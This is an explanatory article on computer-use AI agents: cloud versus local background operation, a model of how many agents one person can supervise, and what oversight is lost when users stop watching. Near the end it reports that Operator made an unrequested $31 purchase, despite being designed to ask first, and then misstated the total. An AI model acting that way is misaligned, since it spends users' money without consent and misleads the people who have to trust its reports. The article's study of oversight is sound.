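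The subscription prices are a poor guide to what the cloud desktops cost. Google's $250 plan also included the company's other new AI features, so it isn't clear how much of the fee paid for Mariner. Much of a GUI agent's cost comes from processing screenshots with a model, which is also necessary when the agent runs on the user's own computer.

Providers still seem to expect to run a great many agents. Venkatapathy and Jnagal wrote in *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* (October 2026) that conventional cloud infrastructure wasn't built for hundreds of millions of agents, so Google had developed a new system for them.

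### The end of Mariner and the return to Chrome

Google shut Mariner down on 4 May 2026. In March, it had moved some of its staff to higher-priority projects, according to a Wired report summarized in The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI*. APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026) quotes the closing message, in which Google told users that the technology had "voyaged to other Google products" and recommended Gemini Agent for complex tasks.

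Google gave no reason in that message. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) points to the computing power that screenshot-based agents need, their slowness and their occasional wrong clicks. It adds that interest had shifted to agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code, which can edit files and write programs as well as click on links. None of this shows that virtual machines in particular were the problem. Project Mariner was also limited to Americans willing to pay $250 a month, so it was never going to have many users.

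Two weeks later, on 19 May, Google announced Gemini Spark. It too runs in the cloud, and it can keep working after the user closes their laptop or locks their phone, according to Digital Trends. At first it mostly worked with Google's own services, such as Gmail, Calendar and Docs, which it can already access through the user's Google account. In June, Google expanded it to many more countries, although *What's new for Gemini Spark* (Google, 2026) lists the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the European Economic Area among the exceptions. Google has since renamed it Task, according to the agency INSIDEA (2026).

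In the summer, Google gave Spark access to the user's own Chrome. Bonk (2026), in *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities*, quotes the company's promise that Spark could "use your logged-in accounts and saved passwords" for tedious errands. Google had moved Mariner out of users' browsers in 2025, but a little over a year later it put an agent back in them so that the agent could use their logins.

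Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Spark can still use a separate browser in the cloud instead of the one on the user's computer. In the local browser, it can reach every site the user is signed in to. With permission, it can also sign in to others using Chrome's password manager, which Google says does not share the passwords with Gemini in Chrome.

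The table compares these arrangements.

| Agent | Where it browses | How it gets past a login | While the user does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariner, December 2024 | The user's active tab | It uses the user's browser, with any existing logins | It can't work, because its tab has to stay in front |
| Operator, January 2025 | Remote browser | The user takes over and types | It works until it needs a login, payment details or a CAPTCHA |
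| Mariner, May 2025 | Virtual machine | The user takes over and types | It works until it needs the user, then waits in a list |
| Gemini Spark, remote browser | Remote browser | The user takes over and types | It can continue with the laptop closed |
| Gemini Spark, local browser | The user's own Chrome | It uses existing logins, or saved ones with permission | It needs the computer and Chrome to stay awake |

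For a task on a site where the user is already logged in, the local browser avoids most of the preparation, but the computer has to stay on. Someone who wants to start a task and close the laptop needs the remote browser, though a login page could interrupt the agent's work.

Spark can run tasks on a schedule, but Google warns that users who are offline when a task starts may be unable to stop it from doing something they didn't intend. Google advises against scheduling anything sensitive.

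Konzelmann expected agents to work in more than one place. In the 2025 interview, Konzelmann described the first Mariner as an agent that ran in the foreground of the user's computer and the second as one that ran on a virtual machine. Konzelmann also saw room for a "middle layer" between them, an agent that runs in the background on the user's own device.

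## How does an agent work in the background on the user's own computer?

Konzelmann's "middle layer" is difficult to build because a desktop computer is normally designed for one person at a time. It has one pointer and one keyboard focus, so everything the user types goes to a single window, usually the one in front. If an agent clicks a cell in a spreadsheet while the user is writing an email, the pointer jumps to the cell, the spreadsheet covers the email, and the rest of the user's sentence goes into the spreadsheet.

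Many desktop agents avoided this conflict by taking over the whole computer. In May 2026, when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code controlled a Mac from the command line, it hid most of the user's other apps until it finished. According to Anthropic, only one session could control the Mac at a time.

In *Inside macOS window internals*, Francesco Bonacci (2026) blames the single pointer and keyboard for the failure of many GUI agent products since 2024. Bonacci works at Cua, which used to recommend running agents in virtual machines rather than on people's own desktops. In April 2026 the company released Cua Driver, which lets an agent operate some windows while the user works in others. Its code is open, so it is a good example of how background control works.

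### Pressing a button without the pointer

Cua Driver is not itself an agent. An agent such as Claude Code or Codex decides what to do, and the driver carries it out. In an introductory exercise from Cua, the agent has to calculate 6 × 7 in the Calculator app:

1. The agent asks for a list of open windows and chooses Calculator.
2. The driver takes a picture of that window alone, which works even if other windows cover it.
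3. The driver also reads the window's accessibility tree, a list of its buttons, fields and labels. Operating systems provide these trees mainly for screen readers and other aids for disabled people.
4. The agent picks the 6 button from the list, and the driver asks the operating system to press it. This requires no position on the screen, so the pointer stays where the user left it.
5. The agent presses the other buttons in the same way, reads the window again and finds 42.

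The agent's coloured cursor is only a drawing that shows where it is working. Cua tells users to check that their own pointer and keyboard focus didn't move. It also warns that a correct answer to six times seven doesn't prove the agent used the calculator, since a model can do that multiplication without one.

The agent needs both the picture and the tree, because the tree names each button and the picture shows anything the tree leaves out or gets wrong. Trees can also be unwieldy. MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature* describes them as long texts in which the right button may be 20 levels deep.

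Some trees also stop updating when another window covers the app. This happens with Slack, Discord, Notion and other apps built on Electron, a framework that runs web pages as desktop programs. To save processing, these apps don't update a tree that nothing seems to be reading. Bonacci got around this with an undocumented macOS function that signals to the app that something is still reading the tree.

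### When the button isn't in the tree

Drawing programs, games and some web pages have few or no useful entries in the tree. The agent then has to click at a position in the picture, which is much harder to do in the background. Bonacci's first three attempts on a Mac each had a problem:

- An ordinary simulated click enters the same stream of events as the user's mouse, so the pointer jumps.
- macOS can also send a click to one particular program. The pointer stays still, but Chrome ignores the click because it lacks details that a real mouse would supply.
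- Bringing Chrome to the front first makes the click work, but it takes the focus away from the user. It can even switch the Mac to a different virtual desktop.

The solution combines three techniques. The first comes from yabai, a program for arranging windows. macOS normally activates an app by notifying it that it is active and then bringing its window forward, but yabai can do the first step without the second. The driver does the same, then sends the click through SkyLight, a private Apple framework for managing windows. Chrome accepts clicks sent this way.

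The third trick is a decoy click. Chrome blocks some actions, such as playing a video, unless the user has recently clicked on something. The driver therefore first clicks at (−1, −1), just outside the screen. No window receives this click, but Chrome counts it as recent activity and accepts the real click a few milliseconds later.

Typing was easier, because macOS has an ordinary function for sending keystrokes to one program.

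Apple does not document the SkyLight function. Bonacci found it by searching the framework's list of function names, and doesn't fully understand why Chrome trusts clicks sent through it. An update to macOS or Chrome could therefore break background clicking without warning. Pressing buttons through the accessibility tree is less likely to break, since it relies on a documented feature that disabled users need.

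*Computer-Use 2.0* (Bonacci, DuPont and Wendt, 2026) reports that Cua tests for such failures with more than 500 checks across Windows, macOS and Linux. To pass, the driver must either actually change the target app without changing the pointer, focus or window order, or cleanly refuse an action it can't do in the background.

Even a click that arrives may have no effect, and some apps report changes they never made. Cua's driver therefore labels each result as confirmed, unverifiable or probably without effect, so the agent can tell when to look again. Each extra look adds to the running time. Cua also offers an add-on that finds buttons in a screenshot when the tree is empty. It takes 2 to 2.5 seconds per screenshot on a Mac and 8 to 9 on Windows, a long delay when the quickest agents need about six seconds for a whole step.

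### Codex in the background

OpenAI announced background computer use in April 2026 in *Codex for (almost) everything*, promising that several agents could work on one Mac "without interfering with your own work in other apps". The feature came from Sky, a Mac assistant that OpenAI had bought along with the team that built it.

MacStories' reviewer, who had also tested Sky, asked Codex to summarize news from Slack, a social media app and a news reader. Codex scrolled through all three with separate cursors while the reviewer answered email. The reviewer found it slower than a skilled person but more precise than competing products, and credited its use of the accessibility tree for the precision. Codex was still working on a more ambitious job, creating and testing automations in Apple's Shortcuts app, after six hours. It had installed dozens and was working out what had gone wrong with some.

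Agents using Cua Driver on a Mac can have several cursors, but they share one keyboard, one screen and one focus. The driver allows only one action at a time, which should rarely cause a noticeable delay because agents spend most of each step waiting for the model.

Sharing a browser is more difficult. In its May 2026 documentation, *Computer Use*, OpenAI suggested that people who wanted to keep browsing have Codex use a different browser. But that browser may not have the user's logins, which are a large part of the reason for running an agent locally. By August, when computer use had become a plugin for the ChatGPT desktop app, OpenAI also offered a Chrome extension that lets the agent open a new tab in the user's regular Chrome and use sites where the user is already signed in.

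In May, Codex also became able to work on a locked Mac with its screen off, so users could send it tasks from their phones, as MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported. Users have to turn this on first. Codex unlocks the Mac for the task but covers every display so nobody nearby can see the desktop. If someone touches the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again.

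Codex still took over the active desktop when computer use reached Windows on 29 May, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* (2026). Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026) recommends starting a task and following it from a phone, which leaves the PC to the agent. Vaughan attributes the restriction to Codex's need to capture the visible screen. Windows doesn't seem to require agents to take over the desktop, since Cua Driver can operate many Windows programs in the background.

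### Claude in the background

Claude gained a background mode in early September 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*, reported that it was in beta for Pro and Max subscribers and worked only on Macs.

Claude now works in the background by default on macOS 15 or later, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. It leaves the pointer and keyboard to the user, and generally waits if the user is in the middle of typing. Claude asks before taking the full screen the first time a task needs it in a session. Users who prefer the old behaviour can choose the "Full control" setting.

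Claude can also operate Windows computers, but Anthropic promises background work only on Macs. Windows users will probably have to stop using the screen while Claude is clicking.

Claude can do some background tasks faster without using the GUI. It first looks for a direct connection to the service, then tries a browser, and operates desktop apps only if neither will work. Anthropic gives the example of collecting messages from Slack, which takes seconds through a direct connection and much longer through the app's window.

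### A second desktop on the same machine

Cua Driver needs its workarounds because the agent and the user share a desktop. Another solution is to give the agent its own desktop on the same computer.

Microsoft's research system *UFO2* (2025) runs its agent in a second desktop on the user's PC. It creates this desktop by connecting the PC to itself through Remote Desktop, a Windows feature normally used to control another computer. The second desktop appears in a window that the user can resize, move or minimize. It has its own mouse and keyboard input, so the agent can click there while the user types in the main desktop. A small panel on the main desktop shows the agent's progress and lets the user answer questions or cancel the task.

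Inside the second desktop, the agent's app is in the foreground, so programs that ignore background clicks should work normally. UFO2 also runs everything under the user's own account, with the same settings and credentials. This is convenient, but it means that only the windows are separate, and the agent can still access the user's data.

Windows' agent workspace runs the agent in a separate Windows session, as UFO2 does, but also gives it its own user account. Microsoft began offering the workspace in November 2025 to Windows Insiders, people who test early versions of Windows. They could use it with Copilot Actions, an agent that works on local files and operates apps, according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025).

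According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), that account can use apps installed for everyone on the PC, but not those that the user installed only for themselves. It can read and change six of the user's personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Since December 2025, Windows has asked for permission before granting access to these folders. The user's browser logins belong to the user's own account, so the agent probably has to sign in to websites again, as it would on a cloud desktop.

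Microsoft considers a separate session more efficient than a full virtual machine for common tasks. The feature was off by default during the preview, and only an administrator could turn it on.

In June 2026 Microsoft announced a more general version for developers. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes sessions that give each agent a separate desktop, clipboard and input devices. But the first release was to support only non-interactive sessions, which are probably of little use to an agent that has to click on things. It was also an early preview, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Recasts Windows as a Platform for AI Agents at Build 2026* (2026) noted that the code came with a warning not to rely on any of its configurations for security yet.

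### What still goes wrong

**The user and the agent can edit the same file.** OpenAI's promise not to interfere covers the user's work "in other apps". If both open a budget spreadsheet, each program may hold its own copy, and whoever saves last can erase the other's changes. Online editors such as Google Docs avoid much of this by merging edits as people type.

Coding tools protect against conflicting edits better than most desktop programs do. According to *Desktop application*, Anthropic's documentation for the desktop version of Claude Code, the built-in editor warns users if a file has changed since they opened it. Parallel sessions also get separate copies of a project if it uses Git, a system for tracking and merging changes. People working on a spreadsheet can similarly give the agent a duplicate, but must then combine the two versions by hand.

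A second desktop doesn't solve this problem. An agent in the Windows workspace has its own pointer, but it works in the user's real Documents folder, not a copy.

The clipboard can cause a similar conflict. On a shared desktop, an agent that copies a cell may replace a paragraph the user was about to paste. Microsoft's newer sessions avoid this by giving the agent a separate clipboard.

**Windows can appear unexpectedly.** Starting an app may bring its window to the front, even if the agent then works in the background. One app can also open another. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email program, and this may open Chrome even if the user never allowed Claude to use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the window from opening.

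Codex can't approve macOS security and privacy prompts or enter an administrator's password, so it has to stop and wait for the user.

**Some apps respond only when they are in front.** Blender, the Unity game engine and many games ignore clicks that Cua Driver sends in the background. The driver can bring the app forward, click and then restore the user's window. According to Bonacci and colleagues, this takes only a few milliseconds, but a key the user presses during that time could still go to the wrong program. Frequent switching would also be distracting, so a long Blender job is a poor choice for background work on a shared desktop.

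Chrome has a smaller problem on a Mac, where it treats the agent's right-click at a position on a web page as a left click. Bonacci saw no way to fix this without a browser extension.

On Linux, how an agent works in the background depends on the software that manages the display. Wayland, the newer of the two main systems, generally doesn't let one program send keystrokes to another program's window. Cua Driver doesn't try to, because the text might end up in whatever the user is writing.

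**An agent can't run while the computer is asleep.** Claude also needs its desktop app to be open. Codex's locked mode helps when a Mac's screen is locked, but not when the Mac is asleep.

In Microsoft's preview, by contrast, Windows would not go to sleep while Copilot had an active conversation, and users who tried to shut down could get a warning that someone else was still using the PC.

### Local or cloud?

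The table compares the local designs with a cloud desktop.

| Where the agent works | Logins | Files | Apps that need to be in front | Must the user's computer stay awake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background windows on a Mac (Codex, Claude, Cua Driver) | The user's own, in the user's browser | Those that the apps can open | May interrupt the user | Yes |
| Second desktop (UFO2) | The user's own | The user's own | Should work normally | Yes |
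| Agent workspace in Windows | Probably needs new ones | Six personal folders, with permission | Should work normally | Yes |
| Cloud desktop | Needs new or saved ones | Online or uploaded files | Work normally | No |

A local agent is most useful when a task depends on things that are already on the computer. To enter figures from a folder of receipts into an old accounting program, a cloud agent would need the receipts, the program and possibly a licence for it, whereas a local agent can open the files and program already there. A local agent has little advantage for comparing flights or searching public websites.

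Direct access also makes mistakes more serious. Anthropic warns that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", so a wrong click can affect the user's real documents. When Codex submits a form in a browser where the user is signed in, the website may treat it as the user's own action. Claude and Codex both need the user's permission for each app, but that doesn't undo a mistake in an approved app.

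An agent on a cloud desktop can damage only that desktop and any accounts and files the user has given it. Microsoft makes this argument for Windows 365 for Agents, a service that gives companies' agents disposable cloud PCs.

Cua has since tried to give agents a separate machine that keeps the user's logins. Its app Cua Spaces can create a virtual machine on the user's own Mac and move an app, such as Chrome or Slack, into it. Once the user approves the transfer, the app opens there still signed in. The agent can then break things in the virtual machine without affecting the user's desktop, but a message it sends from Slack still goes to the user's colleagues.

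## What is gained by running several tasks at once, and what limits the gain?

A user whose agent works in the background can start more tasks before the first is finished. Google let Mariner's users run ten at once. Each task still takes just as long, so the user saves time by waiting for several together. The limit is often the user, who has to explain every task, answer the agents' questions and check the results.

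### A small model of delegation

Four quantities, all in minutes per task, are enough for a rough estimate:

- **T** is the running time.
- **a** is the attention time.
- **s** is the switching cost, the time it takes the user to put down one thing and remember where another one stood.
- **h** is the time the user would need to do the task by hand.

If the agent works in the background, T costs the user no working time. Delegation therefore saves the user time only if

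a + s < h

The 2025 agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes under 30 seconds by hand. Suppose the user needs 1.5 minutes to describe the job and check the result, plus half a minute to switch between tasks. Running the agent in the background would spare the user the 12-minute wait, but the user would still spend two minutes to avoid half a minute of work. Even an instant agent would take more of the user's time than doing the job by hand.

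Now suppose a task takes five minutes by hand, with the other numbers unchanged. Delegating it saves the user three minutes. During the 12 minutes that the agent runs, the user also has time to set six more agents to work, at two minutes each. By then the first agent has finished, and the user can check its result and give it something new. In general, one person can keep about

1 + T / (a + s)

agents busy, which is seven in this example. The user then deals with one task every two minutes, or 30 an hour. An eighth agent would not raise that number, because the user has no time left for it.

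The table shows what happens with fewer or more agents, and with agents that are twice as fast.

| Agents | Tasks per hour if T = 12 | User's time spent per hour if T = 12 | Tasks per hour if T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 9 min | 7.5 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 26 min | 22.5 |
| 4 | 17.1 | 34 min | 30 |
| 7 | 30 | 60 min | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 60 min | 30 |

With faster agents, the user needs only four to reach the maximum, but the maximum is still 30 tasks an hour. Speed matters much more to someone running one or three agents, because it nearly doubles the number of tasks they finish. To raise the maximum, the user has to spend less time on each task. If a + s fell from two minutes to one, the user could finish 60 tasks an hour, but would need 13 agents at the slower speed.

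Working by hand, the same person would finish 12 of these tasks an hour. Three slow agents finish slightly more and leave the user over half the hour for other things. Seven agents finish more than twice as many tasks but take up the user's entire hour. Few people have 30 suitable tasks an hour to hand out, so for most users free time is probably a more realistic benefit than a huge increase in output.

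### What failed tasks cost

So far, every task has succeeded. Suppose instead that the agent succeeds in a share p of its tasks, and that the user notices each failure and does that task by hand. The average task then costs the user a + s + (1 − p)h minutes, and delegation saves time only if

a + s < p × h

For the five-minute task, the agent has to succeed more than 40% of the time to save the user time. At 75%, the user spends an average of 3.25 minutes per task, so the maximum falls from 30 tasks an hour to about 18. Having an agent retry the failed tasks would take less of the user's time, about 2.7 minutes per success, but only if each retry has the same chance of working. An agent that failed because it misunderstood a website may well fail again.

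Long tasks can be worth delegating even to an unreliable agent. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a skilled person about 96 minutes, and the best agent satisfies every checkpoint in about 42% of the tasks. If the user redoes each failed task from scratch, delegating such a task saves time on average as long as explaining and checking it takes less than about 40 minutes (42% of 96). This limit is too strict in that the user can often keep part of a failed attempt, but too generous in assuming that the user catches every failure and that failures only waste time. An agent might, for example, send an email to the wrong customer, which can't be undone.

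### Fan-out, from robots to GUI agents

The formula for the number of agents comes from robotics. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. They calculated it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably while its user ignores it, and interaction effort, which is roughly how long the user needs to get it going again:

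fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction effort

For a GUI agent, T takes the place of neglect time and a + s takes the place of interaction effort.

Olsen and Goodrich warned against treating a long neglect time as a goal, because designers can increase it just by slowing the robot down. The same is true of GUI agents. In the example above, a user can keep seven slow agents busy but only four fast ones, and finishes the same number of tasks either way, so the number of agents running is a poor measure of how much the user gets done.

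Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* (2004) with simulated robots searching a maze for ten targets. People raced each other in groups of eight for cash prizes, and each person had 18 robots available. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, while the most capable ones planned a route around nearby obstacles. On average, participants kept 1.5 of the simplest robots moving, compared with 5.1 of the most capable ones. The researchers calculated about the same interaction effort for both, as expected for robots with identical controls.

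When the simple robots moved three times as fast, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one of them moving all the time.

The prizes mattered because, in earlier trials, many people who received a fixed payment kept fewer robots busy than they could have managed. Supervising several robots was clearly more tiring than supervising one. Fan-out therefore measures what a motivated person can do in a short session, which may be more than the same person would tolerate every day.

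### Why the real limit is lower

The model treats switching time as fixed, but it probably rises with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood divide the time a person spends on a robot into four parts: finding which robot needs help, recalling its situation, deciding what it should do, and giving the command. With more robots, the user has more robots to check and more situations to recall. In the speed test, the interaction effort for one type of robot was nearly 40% higher when people ran about four of them than when they ran fewer than two. Olsen and Goodrich had suspected that recalling each robot's situation would be the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

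Because of this, adding an agent can reduce the number of tasks finished per hour. If every agent after the first added 15 seconds to the switching time, five agents would finish 20 of the 12-minute tasks an hour, but six would finish only about 18, and seven about 17.

Agents also lose time when nobody notices that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured this with 12 people who each supervised four simulated military drones. Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds when drones waited for the operator to finish helping another one.

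Cummings and Mitchell added these waits to interaction time in the fan-out formula, which lowered the predicted number of drones per operator. The drop was 36% with the most automated display, which fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, and up to 67% with the others. One of the worst results came from a display that marked upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

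The drone formula is probably too pessimistic for office work, because a GUI agent with an unanswered question usually just waits, while a neglected drone may fly into enemy fire. If each of three agents waited four minutes per task before the user noticed, output would fall from about 13 tasks an hour to ten. The user could make up for this by starting another agent. Waiting does more harm when a login expires or the last cheap seat on a flight sells out.

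In other ways, robots are a flattering comparison:

- **A stopped robot is easy to spot.** A GUI agent that has misunderstood its task can keep clicking and then report success. Its running time shows how long it can work alone, but not whether the work is any good.
- **The robots all did the same job.** A user who moves from a flight booking to an expense claim has to recall different facts and rules, which makes each switch slower.
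- **The operators had nothing else to do.** Someone who runs agents while writing a report also has to find their way back into the report after every interruption.
- **A task can need its user several times.** An instruction, a question in the middle and a final check can each require a switch. At half a minute each, the three switches would raise a + s from two minutes to three, and the maximum would fall from 30 tasks an hour to 20.

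### Why developers usually run about three agents

Most good measurements of people supervising several AI agents come from programming. Coding agents work mostly with files and text commands, so they rarely compete for a screen or pointer, but their users must still divide their attention among them.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. They usually started another agent because they were waiting. One said, "I don't wanna wait sequentially for things to happen." The participants estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running agents in parallel, nearly as much as they spent working with a single agent.

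Eight of the 14 usually ran three agents, and most ran two to four. One delegated small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud, but this was exceptional.

The interviews suggest why people run so few agents at once. A developer with five or six agents no longer had to wait for them, but had no free time either because they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Another returned to a window and couldn't remember what they had asked the agent to do. Several discovered that an agent had been stuck on a question while they were looking elsewhere.

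Agents could also interfere with each other's work. Eleven of the 14 divided up their code so that no two agents would change the same part. One developer who had let agents overlap found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after the other. GUI agents can cause the same problem if two of them edit the same spreadsheet or fill the same shopping cart.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool to help with this kind of supervision. Before the agents start, it points out which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file. While they work, it summarizes what each has done, and a dashboard shows which agents have finished or need an answer.

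Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with it and another 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it. The last three rows of the table show participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.

| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
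| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of keeping track | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Participants completed 63% more tasks per minute with the tool and ran about one more agent at their busiest. They were also much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but they didn't feel significantly better at correcting the agents. The small rise in their sense of control was not statistically significant either.

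The 63% measures the benefit of better supervision tools rather than of running agents in parallel, because participants could run as many agents as they liked in both halves of the test. In terms of the model, ParallelPilot reduced the switching overhead and the time that agents spent waiting unnoticed.

ParallelPilot helped much less with checking, which takes up a large part of the user's attention time. Nine of the 16 participants found the agents' work equally easy to verify with and without the tool, and the test didn't require them to review any code. They completed a task about every 2.2 minutes with ParallelPilot and every 3.7 minutes without it. If each task had also needed three minutes of review, the same time saving would have increased output by about 27% instead of 63%.

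Some participants thought ParallelPilot made them less familiar with the work. Keeping track of agents by hand was tedious, but it had made them think about what each one was doing. One participant who preferred to work without ParallelPilot admitted to "not thinking as hard" with it. A dashboard can therefore make ordinary switches quicker but leave the user with more to catch up on when an agent needs correcting.

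### When should an agent ask its user a question?

When several agents work for one person, a question from one agent can delay the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In its main example, a manager has several agents that each handle a different purchase. One agent doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders or known only to the manager.

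In each short period of the model, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait. It can also send the manager a question and carry on before the answer arrives. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry penalties, and the aim is to minimize their total.

**An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask its manager sooner.** Searching for the answer takes time away from that work, whereas the agent can keep working while the manager answers. An agent that still has to calculate delivery costs may do best to ask immediately and calculate while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it may do better to search first. In one numerical example, the extra work raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%, though the agent behaves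 optimally in both cases.

Wang and colleagues' result suggests that an agent like GPT-6 Astra, which can keep working in Codex while it waits for an answer, should ask questions early, before it runs out of other work.

**An agent should be able to withdraw a question.** After asking, it can keep searching whenever the manager is unavailable. If it finds the answer, it cancels the question so the manager doesn't have to reply. This makes asking early less wasteful, so it can lead to more questions. In one example, the option to withdraw lowers the total cost by just over 1% but raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks more often is therefore not always making worse use of its user's time.

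**The best question to answer first depends on what else is waiting**, so a fixed urgency score for each task can't always give the right order. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the manager can resolve, the manager should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free to help with C.

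Finding the best order exactly becomes impractical with many tasks, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by calculating how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18 to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking and never searching.

Another experiment tested the method with real language models doing four purchasing tasks and a script playing the manager. When searching was expensive and the manager was available only a quarter of the time, the method cost 11% less on average than one that ignored competition between the agents, although the saving varied widely over the ten trials. When searching was expensive but the manager was always available, the two methods cost exactly the same. Coordinating the agents' questions therefore seems most useful when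 the person answering them is rarely available.

The agents in this test read documents and did not operate a GUI. The model also assumes that every answer is correct and that agents never guess. In the model, the manager answers one question at a time, but a real user is likely to come back from a meeting and answer several in a row, so the agents should have their questions ready when the meeting ends.

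### Splitting one task among several agents

Running separate tasks in parallel does not speed up any single task. When a user needs one result urgently, the agents can shorten the wait only by dividing that task among themselves.

Suppose an agent has to compare the price of a printer at five online shops. It spends a minute planning, two minutes at each shop and a minute putting the results in a table, or 12 minutes in total. If five agents each visit one shop at the same time, the job takes four minutes. The user still gives one instruction and checks one table, so their attention time barely changes.

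A sixth agent would have no shop to visit, and the planning and the table would still take two minutes in total. Tasks in which each step depends on the last are even harder to divide. In the OSWorld 2.0 expense claim task, an agent can't enter the amount until it has found the right receipt, though a second agent could trace the order through the email account in the meantime.

*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of division of labour among GUI agents, which it describes as largely unexplored. A planning agent splits a long task into parts that can run at the same time and gives them to several GUI agents, each on its own desktop. It then combines their results. The benchmark measures success rates, how much the system reduces the number of steps, how much of the work actually happens in parallel, and how many tokens the system uses (the units of text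 and images that a model processes).

The token count matters because dividing a task can make it more expensive. Every agent needs its own instructions and screenshots, and the planner uses the model too. Each desktop also has to start up and may need its own login. If start-up takes a minute in the printer example, the wait still falls from 13 minutes to five, but the provider pays for five start-ups instead of one. If the shops require the user to log in, the user may have to take over five times, which would remove most of the benefit.

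Running tasks in parallel does not always cost more, at least in programming. Long and colleagues cite a coding study in which tools that better identified which parts of a job depended on each other finished 2.1 times as fast, cut model fees by 35% and improved the success rate by 14%. GUI agents might save money in a similar way, because an agent that visits one shop has a much shorter history of screenshots to process than one that visits five. But GUI agents also have to load pages, log in and avoid changing the same cart or document, so the coding figures may not apply to them.

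Splitting helps most when the user has one long task and is waiting for it. A user who has a long queue of tasks and already spends every minute giving instructions and checking results would get each result sooner, but would not finish more tasks in a day.

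## What is lost when the user stops watching?

A user who watches an agent work can stop it before it does something wrong. Users give up this real-time oversight when they send the agent to the background and turn to something else. How much they lose depends on how well they would have watched.

Oversight only works if people can find unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out. To prevent an irreversible mistake, such as a payment or a sent email, the user has to meet four conditions:

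1. The user is looking at the agent's screen.
2. The user notices the sign of trouble.
3. The user understands what it means.
4. The user stops the agent before the irreversible step.

### The $31 eggs

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes what happened when the columnist Geoffrey A. Fowler asked Operator in February 2025 to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery.

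Fowler logged in to several grocery services so that Operator could search them, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to see the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead and clicked around without sending any messages. Fowler walked away from the computer.

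A few minutes later, Fowler's credit card app reported a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and paid a tip and four fees, for a total of $31.43. It never asked for permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before any purchase. It also reported the wrong total, $19.68. OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

Watching would probably have prevented the purchase. Agents in early 2025 often took 20 to 30 seconds per step, so the checkout page was probably on the screen long enough to read. But Fowler had just told Operator to check a final price on another site, and many shops show the final price only at checkout, so a checkout page would have looked like part of the job. Fowler would have had to realize that Operator was about to press the order button, and anyone who knew that Operator was supposed to ask before ordering had a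 good reason to wait for the question.

In another of Fowler's tests, looking at the screen did help. Operator reported finding an internet plan for $13 a month. Fowler was paying $68 and thought the price seemed very low, so checked the browser window. The plan cost $13 less than Fowler's current one, and Operator had missed the minus sign. This mistake was easier to catch because Operator hadn't signed up for anything and the page was still open.

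### How each design makes watching harder

When an agent works in the foreground, a user who stays at the computer can hardly avoid seeing what it does. This annoyed the Project Mariner testers who wanted their browsers back, but it met the first condition.

**In background windows**, the user's email may cover the agent's work. To check on it, the user has to remember to bring the agent's window forward and interrupt their email. In Codex's locked mode, even someone sitting at the desk can't see what the agent is doing. Once the user notices a problem, stopping a local agent is usually easy because the computer is within reach.

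**On a cloud desktop**, the user has to open the live view to see what the agent is doing. If the user closes the laptop, the agent keeps working, but the user can't watch or stop it. Playing back the session later is too late to prevent a payment.

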